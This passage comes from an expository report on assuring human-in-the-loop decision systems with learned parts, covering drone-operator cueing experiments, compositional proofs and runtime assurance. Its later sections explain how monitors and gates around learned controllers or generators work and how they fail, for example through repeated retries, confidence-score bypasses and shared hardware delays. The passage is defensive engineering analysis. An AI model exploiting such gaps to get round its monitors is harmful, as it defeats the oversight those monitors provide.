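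This is good evidence that accuracy matters. It is weaker evidence that the cues help, because a misplaced cue can do harm by drawing attention to the wrong part of the map, which may explain some of the gap. The comparison by Breslow and colleagues avoids this problem because their control condition had no cues.

### The overload model against a plain rule

The second experiment compared the overload model with the hand-written rule. Fifty-two undergraduates took part, and Gartenberg and colleagues analysed data from 45. The task and procedure were otherwise the same.

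| Average per participant | Overload model | Plain rule |
|---|---|---|
| Time from cue to possible contact | 26.84 s | 40.92 s |
| Times the participant looked at the cued situation but dealt with something else first | 5.32 | 12.17 |
| Time from looking at the cue to acting | 5.50 s | 7.31 s |
| Dangers resolved after looking | 93.91% | 93.72% |
| Instances of damage | 3.77 | 2.70 |

The differences in the first three rows are statistically significant, but the difference in damage is not (*p* = 0.31). Average damage was lower with the plain rule.

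The two groups did tend to fail in different ways. Gartenberg and colleagues distinguish three types of error. In a noticing error, the participant never looks at the threatened aircraft. In a time-out error, they look too late to act. In a delay error, they look in time but turn to something else and don't come back soon enough. Delay errors made up a larger share of the errors with the plain rule, and noticing errors a larger share with the overload model, although the difference in noticing errors fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.07). Time-out errors were about equally common in both groups.

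These patterns fit the timing of the cues. A warning 41 seconds ahead leaves time to finish another job first, and the participant may then forget the aircraft or misjudge how long the other job will take. A warning 27 seconds ahead is more urgent, but someone absorbed in a photograph has less time to notice it. Gartenberg and colleagues suggest giving two cues, one early and one at the critical moment, but their experiments did not test this combination.

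### What the second experiment means for the combination

The case for a learned component in this system was that it would help operators enough to justify adding a new way for the system to fail. The second experiment showed no such advantage over the plain rule. It had no group without cues, so it doesn't show how much either version helped. But a designer choosing between the two has no demonstrated benefit to justify the extra difficulty of assuring the learned version.

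The learned trigger also needs an eye tracker. Across both experiments, the team discarded data from 14 of 81 participants (17%) because the eye tracker had recorded nothing or its data were poor. Designers of an operational system would need to specify what happens to the warnings when the eye tracker fails, and the simplest option is to use the plain rule.

On this evidence, the plain rule is the better choice for RESCHU. Gartenberg and colleagues give reasons to think that its typical failure, the delay error, would be less common outside the laboratory. Experienced operators may understand the timing of the task better than students, and people who face serious consequences may be less willing to put off a response.

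However, the experiment doesn't show that the two triggers are equally good. A *p*-value of 0.31 means that if there were no true difference, about 31% of experiments this size would still produce a gap at least this large. It doesn't directly measure the size of the true difference, but the published statistics can be used to estimate it roughly. *F* = 1.04 corresponds to *t* ≈ 1.02, so the observed difference of 1.07 has a standard error of about 1.07/1.02 ≈ 1.05. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 fewer instance of damage with the overload model to about 3 more. Since the averages are around three, a difference at either end of that range would matter a great deal.

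The first experiment also suggests that the data are noisy. One of its groups had the same overload model, task and kind of participant as a group in the second experiment, but averaged 1.86 instances of damage, compared with 3.77 in the second. That gap is larger than the one between the overload model and the plain rule.

To show that two triggers are equivalent, researchers have to decide in advance the largest difference they would treat as unimportant, and collect enough data to rule out anything larger. Narrowing the interval to half an instance of damage either way would take roughly 17 times as many participants, assuming the same variation between participants. Letting each participant use both triggers, or running longer sessions, could reduce the number needed.

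The result also comes from tests of only one threshold, one small model and five aircraft. With more aircraft, the plain rule would make more hazards flash at once, and Gartenberg and colleagues expect later cues to be more useful in complex tasks that put a heavy load on memory. A modern learned component could use far more information than three numbers. These 2013 experiments can't show how well such a component would do, but they show that its developers should compare it with the plain rule.

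### Testing an assistant on simulated users

Experiments with people are slow, and each design change may require a new one. *High Assurance Human-Centric Decision Systems* therefore proposed a second learned component, user models that stand in for participants. Pickett, Aha and Trafton (2013) also discussed this use of models in *Acquiring User Models to Test Automated Assistants*.

Behavioural cloning is a common way to build a user model. Developers record each situation a participant faced and what they did next, then fit a function that predicts the action from the situation. In RESCHU, the situation might include the positions of the aircraft and hazards, and the action might be to add a waypoint or open a photograph. The fitted function can then play the game. A model fitted to a cautious participant would steer early, while one fitted to someone who concentrates on photographs would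 often steer late.

This makes it possible to ask how much help suits each user. *Building high assurance human-centric decision systems* describes the team's pilot study of this question. Simulated users suit such a study because developers can run the same model through the same sequence of hazards at every level of assistance, whereas a real person would remember the sequence and improve with practice. But the study can only identify the best level for each model. The prediction that the same level is best for the person being modeled still needs to be tested with people.

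Simulated users are good for finding faults and discarding weak designs. If an agent floods every simulated user with cues, or makes a hazard flash on and off as the probability hovers around the threshold, developers can fix the problem before they recruit human participants. They can also run thousands of sessions to look for rare combinations of events. Failures found this way are worth investigating even if the user model is crude.

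Success is harder to interpret because people change their behaviour when the assistance changes. In the second experiment by Gartenberg and colleagues, participants with the earlier cue were more than twice as likely to look at a danger and put off dealing with it. A user model fitted only to people with the later cue would have had few examples of this delay, so it might have responded to the early cue at once and made the plain rule look better than it was.

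Developers can test for this weakness. Google Research's *ConvApparel*, a project on simulated users for conversational assistants, fits a simulator only to conversations with a good assistant, then runs it with a bad assistant that was not in the fitting data. A faithful simulator should react to the bad assistant as real people did. The equivalent test for RESCHU would fit user models to the group with late cues and check whether they predict the delays in the group with early cues.

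Language models can also simulate users, but *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) found that models trained as assistants did this poorly, and that better assistants made worse simulators. Developers train assistants to give thorough, well-organised answers, whereas real users often put in only partial effort and refine their requests as they go. The finding concerns conversations, but there is a similar risk in supervisory control, where a simulated operator that is more attentive than real operators would make almost any warning system look effective.

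### Newer work on workload and advice

Later researchers looked for ways to predict overload without an eye tracker. In *Real-time prediction of short-timescale fluctuations in cognitive workload* (Boehm, Matzke and colleagues, 2021), participants monitored and refueled three, five or seven simulated aircraft. Every three to five seconds a buzzer vibrated, and participants had to press a foot pedal. Slow or missing responses indicated they had little attention to spare. The team tried to predict these responses from what had just happened in the main task.

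Knowing which events had occurred did little to help predict the responses. Measures of how well the operator was keeping track of the aircraft's fuel levels predicted them much better. The team fitted its models to some participants and tested them on others, which is a fairer test than predicting the same people's data. Once the models exist, operators no longer need the buzzer. But the study did not test whether an assistant using the predictions would improve performance.

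In *Predicting Air Traffic Controller Workload from Eye-Tracking Data with Machine Learning*, Lemetti, Meyer and colleagues recorded the eye movements of 18 air traffic controllers in a simulator under light, moderate and heavy task loads. Using professionals is an improvement on using students. However, Boehm and colleagues point out that classifying periods of work into a few such levels is not enough for an adaptive system, which has to anticipate changes within a single task early enough to act on them.

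The advising agent by Barr and colleagues recommends what the operator should do next, rather than only giving a warning. Its developers had recordings from only a few human operators, so they generated more. They estimated how long each operator took over each kind of action, then replayed the recordings in a simulator with some of the actions changed. After checking statistically that the new sequences resembled the real ones, they trained a model on both to predict the long-term benefit of an action. During a mission, the agent ranks the possible actions by predicted benefit and shows the best ones to the operator, who is free to ignore them.

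Barr and colleagues then tested the agent with real people, who performed significantly better with its advice than in the baseline conditions. This is stronger evidence than a test on simulated users alone. A learned component also has a larger role in this task than in RESCHU, where software can calculate exactly whether a straight path crosses a circle. There is no similarly simple formula for whether changing a drone's altitude now will lead to more victims found by the end of the mission. The team says finding the best policy is intractable, so the agent relies on estimates.

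Operators can miss even good advice when they are attending to something else. In a preliminary experiment, the team put the agent's messages and the drones' alerts in separate tabs. Operators felt under pressure to respond to the alerts and often missed important messages from the agent, so the team put messages and alerts in a single list, in different colours.

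## What does a proof about the whole system say about its learned parts?

A designer who adds a learned component to a system like RESCHU may also have a proof about that system. What the proof covers depends on which property it establishes. To compare cases, write the system as four parts that run together:

S ∥ L ∥ H ∥ E

S is the conventional software, L the learned component, H the operator and E the environment, which includes the aircraft and the hazards. The sign ∥ means the parts run at the same time and affect each other only through shared events and values. P is the property the designer wants to hold in every run.

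### Three forms of claim

An unconditional claim is that the system has property P whatever its learned component L does. To prove it, analysts assume that L can produce any output at any moment. A conditional claim is that P holds if L meets a contract A. A probabilistic claim is that P holds with at least a stated probability, given measurements of how L behaves.

| Form of claim | What someone must show about L | Who shows it |
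|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | L affects the system only through the outputs in the model | Engineers of the conventional software |
| Conditional | L meets A for every input that can occur | Developers of L |
| Probabilistic | L's error rates, on data that represent real operation | Testers, and whoever decides where the system will operate |

Even an unconditional claim requires that the learned component L be unable to overwrite the memory of S, because L might otherwise break P without ever making a bad prediction. Preventing this is an ordinary engineering task that doesn't require knowing how accurate L is.

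One system illustrates all three forms. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) analyses experimental software that steers an aeroplane along a taxiway. A neural network estimates from camera images how far the plane is from the centre line and which way it is pointing. A conventional controller then turns left, turns right or goes straight. One required property is that the plane stays within 8 metres of the centre line. If the network makes no errors, the property holds. If there is no limit on the errors the network can make, the plane can leave the taxiway, so the unconditional claim is false.

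The team then calculated the weakest assumption, which is the least restrictive condition on the network that keeps the plane safe. This condition allows some mistakes. For example, when the plane is right of the centre and pointing further right, the network may wrongly report that the plane is near the centre as long as it reports the heading correctly, because the controller turns left in either case.

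For the probabilistic form, *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes running the network on 11,108 test images and counting how often it reported each true position as each possible estimate. These frequencies, combined with a model of the controller and the plane, give the probability that the plane leaves the taxiway. The network's estimates can be poor. In Păsăreanu and colleagues' model, a plane more than 2.7 metres to one side of the centre line had a 68% chance of being reported as central.

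A measured detection rate is only an estimate, so *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) uses an interval for each rate. The resulting safety bound is reliable if every interval contains the true rate, and they all do so only with a stated probability. The rates can also change with the surroundings, so *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) measures them separately for each environmental condition.

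Shaw argues that because generative AI is statistical, any assurance about its results can only be probabilistic. This is a good reason to doubt a firm claim about what L will output, but it doesn't affect an unconditional claim, which is about what S does with any output L might produce.

### The assume-guarantee rule

Checking a whole system at once quickly becomes impractical. The number of states can be the product of the numbers in its parts, as *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) explains, so two parts with 1,000 states each can have a million combinations. The assume-guarantee rule lets analysts check the parts separately. Write ⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩ for "any system that contains M and satisfies A also satisfies P". The rule has two premises and a conclusion:

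1. ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩
2. ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩
3. Therefore ⟨true⟩ M₁ ∥ M₂ ⟨P⟩

"True" means there is no assumption. For a conditional claim about a decision system, M₁ is S, H and E together, and M₂ is L.

*Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018) gives the example of a car that must stop within three seconds when a traffic light turns red. M₁ is the brakes and the vehicle, and the first premise is that the car stops within three seconds of M₁ receiving the label "red". M₂ is a neural network, and the second premise is that it outputs "red" whenever the light is red. Because the first premise doesn't involve images and the second doesn't involve brakes, different teams can work on them with different tools.

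The second premise is usually harder to establish. For the taxiing network, Păsăreanu and colleagues call a formal proof infeasible, partly because the network is complex and partly because nobody can precisely model the camera and the light. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) divides the work in a similar way between proofs and tests. The proofs assume that the perception component meets a contract and show, for example, that a car stays in its lane. Tests on recorded data are used to show that the component does meet the contract. Although the proofs are rigorous, their conclusions about the car are therefore only as certain as the tests.

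Contracts can also be chained. *CUBICS* (2026) presents a method for estimating the safety of learned components in different situations. In this method, a perception component's guarantee can be evidence for an assumption made by the component that uses its output.

### Circular assumptions

The rule requires someone to establish A without relying on M₁. When two parts depend on each other, it is tempting to let each one's guarantee serve as the other's assumption. Suppose the RESCHU display flashes a hazard once the predictor flags it. To save computing time, the predictor examines only hazards that are already flashing. Both parts meet their contracts:

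- Display: if the predictor eventually flags the hazard, the hazard eventually flashes.
- Predictor: if the hazard eventually flashes, the predictor eventually flags it.

Each part waits for the other, so the hazard never flashes. Both contracts are true, but a circular rule would conclude from them that the hazard eventually flashes, so the rule is unsound.

Circular reasoning can work if it moves forward in time. Suppose two aircraft start in separate lanes, and each stays in its lane at the next time step provided the other has stayed in its own so far. Neither can be the first to leave, so by induction both stay in their lanes forever. *Automated Synthesis of Controllers for Search and Rescue from Temporal Logic Specifications* (2013) uses an induction of this kind, in which no controller has to assume anything about another's next step. *Modular Control Plane Verification via Temporal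 Invariants* (2022), which deals with computer networks, writes the time into the assumptions for the same reason. Induction doesn't work for the display and the predictor because the hazard is neither flagged nor flashing at first, so the induction has no starting point.

Informal arguments about people can have the same fault. A designer might accept a high alarm threshold because operators notice most hazards themselves, and also let operators concentrate on photographs because the predictor will warn them of hazards. Each decision looks reasonable if the other safeguard works.

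### Three claims about RESCHU

#### "No rerouting without confirmation"

The proof derives this invariant from the rerouting table without assuming anything about L. The invariant would hold even if L proposed absurd detours or a hundred detours a minute, the operator pressed buttons at random, and the hazards jumped anywhere, provided that the code matches the table and that Confirm becomes true only when the operator presses the button.

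The claim would become conditional if the designers replaced the button with speech recognition so that operators could keep their hands on the map controls. A learned component would then produce the Confirm event, and the claim would need a contract stating that the recogniser never reports a confirmation the operator did not give. The table and its proof would not change, so someone who looked only at them would not notice the new condition.

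#### "A cue appears whenever the operator is about to miss a hazard"

Analysts can prove that S flashes a hazard within half a second after the predicted probability passes the threshold. Everything else depends on L, whose contract would have to guarantee that whenever the operator is about to miss a hazard, the predicted probability passes the threshold while there is still time to steer.

Even a predictor with perfectly accurate probabilities would break this contract. Suppose the threshold for showing a cue is 0.05, and the predicted probability that the operator will miss the hazard is 0.04 in each of 100 situations. Operators will then miss about four of these hazards without receiving a cue. The designers accepted such misses when they set the threshold, so they can defend only a probabilistic claim, such as "a cue appears in at least 95% of the cases in which the operator would otherwise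 miss the hazard".

With the plain rule, by contrast, the claim follows from geometry and correct position data, because every hazard the operator is about to miss lies across a path.

#### "No aircraft enters a hazard"

This claim depends on L, H and E together, because the cue only warns the operator, who then has to steer the aircraft. In the worst case, a hazard lands about 9.6 seconds ahead of an aircraft. The predictor runs twice a second, so up to half a second can pass before its next run, and the display may take another half second. That leaves about 8.6 seconds for the operator to see the flash, decide what to do and steer, even if the predictor flags the danger at its first opportunity. Participants with the overload model took an average of 5.5 seconds to act after looking at the cue.

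A proof would therefore need three contracts. L must flag the danger immediately, H must always respond within 8.6 seconds, and E must never put a hazard closer than 50 pixels or make an aircraft too slow to turn. The RESCHU experiments show that people don't reliably meet the contract for H.

A probabilistic version is possible. Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025), in *ScenicProver*, present a tool that combines contracts supported by proofs, tests or plain assumptions. If two contracts hold with probabilities of at least *p*₁ and *p*₂, both hold together with a probability of at least:

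*p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1

The bound covers the worst case, in which the two failures never coincide. If the predictor flags 99% of threats in time and operators resolve 94% of the threats it flags, the bound is 0.99 + 0.94 − 1 = 0.93, so as many as 7 threats in 100 could still end in damage. For a session with ten threats, the same reasoning guarantees only a 30% chance of no damage.

Each figure from testing also has a confidence level, and the tool multiplies these levels, so two results at 99.9% confidence support a combined result at about 99.8%. This assumes that the results are independent, which would be doubtful if, for example, both came from the same participants.

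### Using a proof to support the wrong claim

A proof that the software never reroutes an aircraft without confirmation does not show that its warnings are reliable or that its aircraft are safe. A common mistake is to call the system "formally verified" without naming the property proved, which lets people infer these other properties. The abstract of *Building high assurance human-centric decision systems* can be misread in this way because it promises "high assurance that the system behaves as intended". A reader might take "as intended" to include warning overloaded operators in time, although the abstract assigns the cognitive model to performance.

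Analysts can check for this mistake by replacing L with something useless and seeing whether the proof still works. The rerouting proof still works with a predictor that never flags anything, even though the claim about cues is plainly false for that predictor. The proof therefore can't be evidence for the claim about cues, however carefully the analysts checked it, and is at most weak evidence that the team is careful.

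The opposite mistake is to treat a good test score for L as evidence about the whole system. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that strong benchmark performance doesn't establish that the integrated system behaves correctly. For example, an excellent overload predictor doesn't help if S sends its cue to the wrong hazard.

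People can also quote a conditional proof without its condition. Zheng and colleagues point out that a guarantee about one component means something only if someone has shown that its assumptions hold. They treat a written contract for a learned component as a record of what its developers expect, not as a guarantee in itself.

### Properties without an exact definition

A contract for L has to state what L should get right. Software can calculate whether two aircraft are on a collision course from their positions and velocities, so analysts can write that condition as a formula. "The operator is overloaded" has no such formula, and each obvious substitute has a problem:

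- The operator has been busy for more than 70% of the time. This is measurable, but it describes a general decline in performance. An operator who is busy 60% of the time can still miss a hazard.
- The predicted probability of damage is above the threshold. This makes the contract true by definition, since L flags exactly the cases that L flags.
- The operator would miss the hazard without a cue. This is closest to what the designers mean, but once the hazard has flashed and the operator has steered, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise.

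Experimenters can estimate the last of these for a group by comparing sessions with and without cues, but a contract containing the word "whenever" requires determining it for a single threat, which they can't do.

Perception has a milder version of this problem. Nobody can write a formula over pixels that defines a picture of a red light, and in 2018 Păsăreanu and colleagues noted that researchers had no agreed formal definition of correctness for learned components. But testers can check the network's answer against the light's actual color, while they have no similar record of whether an operator was overloaded.

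Barke and Murali (2026), in *Agents as Software*, make the general point that a specification can have an exact logical form even when its basic terms are inexact. Their example is a cooking agent with a rule about "rotten food", where a fallible model may have to decide which food is rotten. They also note that one run of a system can produce different event logs, some of which satisfy the specification while others violate it. In RESCHU, an operator might glance at a threatened aircraft and then forget it. If the log counts a glance as noticing the danger, the predictor did not need to cue the operator, but if it counts only steering, the predictor broke its contract by not flagging the hazard.

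Designers can replace the vague term with one that software can calculate. For example, they could require a cue whenever an aircraft is within 15 seconds of a hazard and the operator has not looked at either for 10 seconds. Analysts could prove that S meets this requirement, assuming the position and eye-tracking data are correct. Experiments would then have to test whether the rule catches the operators who need help. Designers who can state the requirement this exactly may also no longer need a learned component, since they have already written the rule by hand.

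### Is a conditional proof still useful?

The usual defence of a conditional proof is that it identifies exactly what remains to be shown, even if it only moves the difficulty into the assumption A. The taxiing system supports this. The simplest model of its controller and plane had 99 states, while the assumption about the network's outputs needed only 7. An industrial partner is using conditions that the team derived from the analysis to help write requirements for the network. Those conditions are easier to meet than perfect accuracy because they permit errors that don't endanger the plane.

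A conditional proof can also show where testing is most needed. Vin and colleagues analysed an emergency braking system that takes the median of three distance readings, from a radar, a laser and a camera with a learned component. They assumed that the radar and the laser were accurate under the conditions their manufacturers specify. They proved that when both sets of conditions held, the median was accurate too, whatever the camera's reading. This covered 35% of the scenes, so the team could spend all its testing time on the other 65%. After eight hours, they had shown that the car kept its distance with a probability of at least 94.59%, compared with 91.55% from testing the whole system without this division. A similar analysis of a drone raised the bound from 99.61% to 99.81%.

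These bounds depend on assumptions about the sensors and the brakes, and on how closely the simulator resembles the real world. The tool lists each assumption next to the proofs and test results, so a reviewer can see which ones to question. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) goes further by checking its guarantees against data from the setting where the system will operate.

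How much a conditional proof achieves depends on how different A is from P. For the taxiing system, P concerns the position of a plane and A concerns the outputs of a network, so connecting them took substantial analysis. For the claim about cues, A is almost the same as P with half a second removed, so the proof, though correct, leaves nearly all the work still to be done.

The proof about aircraft and hazards is more useful, although people don't meet its contract for the operator. It shows that the operator must respond within 8.6 seconds, a limit set by the aircraft's speed and the distance to the nearest new hazard. Halving the speed would give the operator about 18 seconds, with no change to the predictor.

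## Can a verified safeguard make the proof independent of the learned part?

In RESCHU, the claim that no aircraft enters a hazard needed contracts for the predictor, the operator and the environment, because the software only warns. If the designers let conventional software steer an aircraft away when time is running out, the claim would depend on whether that software steps in early enough and steers correctly, which engineers can specify and analyse. It would no longer depend on whether the predictor flags the danger or the operator responds. In this approach, called runtime assurance, software monitors a component during operation and overrides it before it crosses a safety limit.

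### The Simplex architecture

The classic design for runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture, which Seto, Krogh, Sha and Chutinan described in 1998 as a way to upgrade a control system safely while it runs. It has four parts:

- The unverified controller steers most of the time. It can be a neural network, or anything else that performs well but is too complex to verify.
- The fallback is a simple controller that engineers have verified.
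- The monitor reads the state of the system at regular intervals.
- The switching rule decides from each reading which controller steers next.

The fallback doesn't have to do the same job as the unverified controller. Zheng and colleagues give emergency braking, hovering and aborting the task as examples of fallbacks. They describe Simplex as separating capability from authority. Developers can make the learned controller as capable as they like, but its commands reach the vehicle only while the monitor's conditions hold.

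### When the monitor has to switch

The monitor must switch control to the fallback before the aircraft reaches a hazard, while the fallback can still succeed. From every state that the monitor permits, the fallback must be able to bring the aircraft to safety within one decision cycle plus its own manoeuvre time, even if the unverified controller behaves as badly as possible during that cycle.

Take an aircraft that flies at 5.2 pixels per second, a monitor that decides every 0.5 seconds, and a fallback turn that needs 10 seconds to get clear of a hazard. In the worst case, the aircraft closes on the hazard at full speed the whole time. The monitor must then switch at a distance of at least:

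5.2 × (0.5 + 10) = 54.6 pixels

Switching at 54 pixels would be too late, because the aircraft could fly another 2.6 pixels before the next decision, leaving 51.4, and the turn may take 52 pixels. If the measured position can be wrong by 5 pixels, the monitor has to switch at a measured distance of 59.6 pixels (52 + 2.6 + 5).

The calculation above treats the check as instantaneous. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) prove in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* that if a check can take up to one full cycle, it is enough to look ahead two cycles plus the time the fallback needs. The extra cycle covers the delay between reading the position and reaching a verdict. In the example, this raises the distance to 5.2 × (1 + 10) = 57.2 pixels.

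This 10-second turn would be too slow for RESCHU, where a hazard can land 50 pixels from an aircraft, which is already inside the switching distance. A workable fallback would have to clear the hazard within 8.6 seconds without flying into any other hazard that landed in the meantime. Stopping would be much easier for a drone that can hover, and it would keep the drone safe indefinitely because no hazard can land on top of an aircraft. If the drone could stop in two seconds, the switching distance would be only 5.2 × (1 + 2) = 15.6 pixels.

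Any such distance depends on how accurately the model describes the vehicle's motion. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) built a Simplex system for a delivery robot that had to stay within one metre of its path, and deliberately reversed its steering during runs. In a simulation that used the same equations as the safety analysis, looking one cycle (0.05 seconds) ahead kept the robot within the limit in all 4,000 runs. With the same setting, the real robot exceeded the limit in every configuration, with maximum deviations of 5 to 12 metres. Looking ten cycles ahead kept it within the limit in most configurations, and looking fifteen ahead did so in all of them.

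The team then used the system to guard a neural network that had learned to steer by imitating a human driver. With a look-ahead of twelve cycles, the robot strayed at most 0.41 metres in three runs, and the fallback took over about once per run, for roughly a second. The results are encouraging, but the team found the right look-ahead by experiment. So although the analysis behind the fallback is a proof, the evidence that the real robot stays within one metre comes from tests.

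### Shielding a learned policy

Simplex replaces the whole controller, whereas a shield checks each proposed action and blocks or changes only the unsafe ones. This suits reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. The shield applies the same condition as before and permits an action only if the fallback would still work in the state that follows.

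Suppose a learned policy can fly straight, turn left or turn right for half a second at a time, and the fallback again needs 52 pixels. At 56 pixels from a hazard directly ahead, the shield permits all three actions, because flying straight would leave 53.4 pixels. At the next step, flying straight would leave 50.8, so the shield blocks it. The policy can still choose between left and right if the fallback would work after either turn. Under the Simplex rule, the fallback would take over at this point.

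A shield can also operate during training, so the policy can learn to avoid hazards without flying into them. Zheng and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, using shielding for individual unsafe actions and switching to the fallback for more serious problems, such as a failed assumption about the sensors.

Near the boundary, a shield may intervene and withdraw many times in quick succession. Jäger and colleagues point out that this makes the motion jerky and wears out actuators. Their system avoids rapid switching by returning control to the learned controller only once the robot is back in a smaller region close to its path.

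### Can the safety case ignore the learned component?

Runtime assurance seems to let developers retrain or replace a learned component without redoing the safety case, the structured argument that the system is safe. In *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) work out when this is true. They call anything that proposes actions a generator, whether it is a neural network, a language model or a search program. A gate either admits a proposal or hands control to the fallback, and the safety case is meant to depend only on the gate.

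#### Why checking proposals one by one fails

A common kind of gate tests each proposal separately, with the test adjusted so that an unsafe proposal has at most a 5% chance of passing. However, generators often try again after a rejection, or produce many proposals and use whichever one passes. If every proposal is unsafe and the test's errors are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* proposals passes is:

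1 − (1 − 0.05)ᵏ

This is 40% for ten proposals and 92% for fifty. The generator doesn't have to be hostile, because ordinary retrying is enough.

The risk from retrying depends on how the test's errors are related. If the test always errs on all the proposals together, retrying adds no risk, but if it never errs on two at once, twenty attempts make a failure certain. Designers rarely know which case they are in, so the 5% figure for one proposal doesn't limit the risk for the system.

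#### Conditions that restore the promise

Wan and colleagues prove that, under three conditions, the safety case does not have to depend on the generator. "Unsafe" here includes any action that could leave the fallback unable to recover.

1. The gate certifies a whole set of actions, and designers limit the probability that this set contains any unsafe action.
2. The generator has no way around the gate. If its proposal is outside the certified set, the fallback takes over.
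3. Engineers have shown in advance that the system stays safe as long as it executes only safe proposals and the fallback takes over from states it can handle.

The reasoning behind the first condition is that even a hostile generator can't get an unsafe action executed if the set contains only safe ones, but it could choose an unsafe action if the set contains one. The worst-case probability of executing an unsafe proposal is therefore exactly the probability that the set contains an unsafe action, regardless of the number of attempts.

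Over a whole run with decisions at steps *t* = 1, 2, ..., *T*, the bound is:

P(safety violation) ≤ Γ + Σ εₜ + η

Γ is the probability that the true state ever falls outside the gate's estimated region. εₜ is the probability that, at step *t*, the gate admits an action that is unsafe somewhere in that region. η is the remaining risk in the argument the engineers made in advance, such as the risk that the fallback fails.

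The errors εₜ add up over a session. Ten minutes at two decisions per second is 1,200 decisions, so if each εₜ is 1 in 10,000, their sum is 0.12. This term alone then adds 12 percentage points to the bound on the chance of a violation. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend calculating the set with a deterministic method, which makes every εₜ zero. If Γ and η are each 0.001, the bound is then 0.2%. Simplex with perfect knowledge of the state is a special case in which only η remains.

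The bound does not refer to the generator, so it still holds if developers replace the generator mid-run. A poor generator makes the fallback take over more often, which reduces performance but not safety. In terms of the three forms of claim, the learned component needs no contract.

#### Hidden ways around the gate

The second condition rules out shortcuts such as skipping the gate's check whenever the generator outputs a high confidence score. A gate with this shortcut offers no protection, because a generator can output a high score every time. Using the generator's suggestions to narrow an already certified set, however, is harmless.

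Shared hardware can also make the safeguard depend on the learned part. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) lists sensors, power, processors, memory, communication and timing among the shared resources that a safety case must examine. For example, if a learned controller and its monitor run on the same processor, a heavy calculation by the controller could delay the monitor. In the earlier example, each half-second of delay brings the aircraft 2.6 pixels closer to the hazard.

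Wan and colleagues' result is purely mathematical and takes the list of safe actions in each state as given. It covers only one gate, so a system with a separate gate for each aircraft, where each gate has different information, would need further analysis.

### When the gate can't tell two situations apart

A gate has to act on what it can observe. Suppose an aircraft is either 52 or 58 pixels from a hazard, and the monitor must switch at 54.6. Continuing is safe at 58 pixels but not at 52. Three quantities describe the gate's position:

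- α is the probability that the gate permits the aircraft to continue at 52 pixels.
- β is the probability that it refuses at 58 pixels.
- δ measures how well the observations distinguish the two distances, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). Statisticians call it the total variation distance.

Wan and colleagues prove that α + β + δ ≥ 1. At 52 pixels, the gate permits the aircraft to continue with probability α. Observations at 58 pixels differ from those at 52 by at most δ, so at 58 pixels the gate permits the aircraft to continue with probability at most α + δ and refuses with probability at least 1 − α − δ.

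If one position reading has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10 pixels, δ is about 0.24. A gate that wrongly permits the aircraft to continue only 1% of the time must wrongly stop it at least 75% of the time. With a standard deviation of 2 pixels, δ is about 0.87 and the minimum rate of wrong stops falls to 12%. Redesigning the gate can't improve on these figures without better observations. More readings can help, but only if their distribution differs between the two situations.

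Designers can avoid the dilemma by building the system so that the dangerous situation never arises, or by choosing an action that is safe in both situations, such as turning away early. If no action is safe in both, the gate has to hand control to the fallback.

Wan and colleagues warn against treating a collection of separate 95% intervals as a 95% estimate of the whole state. For example, five aircraft have ten position coordinates between them. If the gate uses a 95% interval for each coordinate and the errors are independent, all ten intervals contain the true values only about 60% of the time.

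### Sharing information between the two channels

Runtime assurance usually keeps learned outputs away from the safety software so that a fault in one can't spread to the other. The safety software therefore has less information and has to be more conservative. For example, an earlier design called Perception Simplex uses a simple laser-based detector to find obstacles that a car's neural network has missed, and then brakes to a full stop. But it can't determine which lane an obstacle is in, so it also stops for harmless ones.

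*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) lets information flow both ways between the safety software and the learned system. The safety software can use the learned system's estimate of the lane boundaries, and it can send the learned system a warning about an obstacle so that the car can plan a new route before the brakes come on.

The safety software may use a learned output only if that output is independent of the function the software guards. To check this, engineers draw a graph with an arrow from each function to every function that depends on it. Lane detection and obstacle detection, for example, are independent if no path of arrows leads from one to the other. When guarding the obstacle detector, the safety software may not use the output of an image-processing step that feeds the detector, because a single fault in that step could cause errors in both the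 detector and its safeguard.

The team tested each link separately in simulation. In the first set of tests, the learned system missed a parked obstacle, with ten runs for each design:

| Design | Obstacle in the car's lane | Obstacle in the next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | Collided in every run | Completed all 10 runs |
| Perception Simplex | Stopped safely in every run | Completed 1 of 10 runs |
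| With learned lane information | Stopped safely in every run | Completed 7 of 10 runs |

In a different simulator, telling the planner about the obstacle let the car complete 29 of 39 runs instead of stopping. The team has not tested both links in the same system. The guarantee also assumes that obstacles don't move and that the sensors work.

The main doubt concerns reliance on lane detection, which adds risk when lane and obstacle detection fail together. Bansal and colleagues argue that this reliance adds no new assumption, because a car with faulty lane detection is already unsafe. Let *f*₁ be the probability that a lane fault makes the car behave unsafely, *f*₂ the same probability for an obstacle fault, and *f*₃ the probability that the lane fault also misleads the safety software. When both functions are faulty, the probability of unsafe behaviour is *f*₁ with Perception Simplex and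 *f*₁ + *f*₂*f*₃(1 − *f*₁) with shared lane information. If *f*₁ is 0.2 and the others are 0.5, sharing doubles the probability of unsafe behaviour from 0.2 to 0.4. Without safety software, it would be 0.6.

Joint failures may not be rare. In the experiment, one neural network produced both the lane and the obstacle estimates from the same camera and laser data. The graph treats the two functions as independent, but fog could degrade both at once. Whether the sharing is worthwhile depends on how often both degrade together, which the experiments did not measure.

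### Gates around language-model agents

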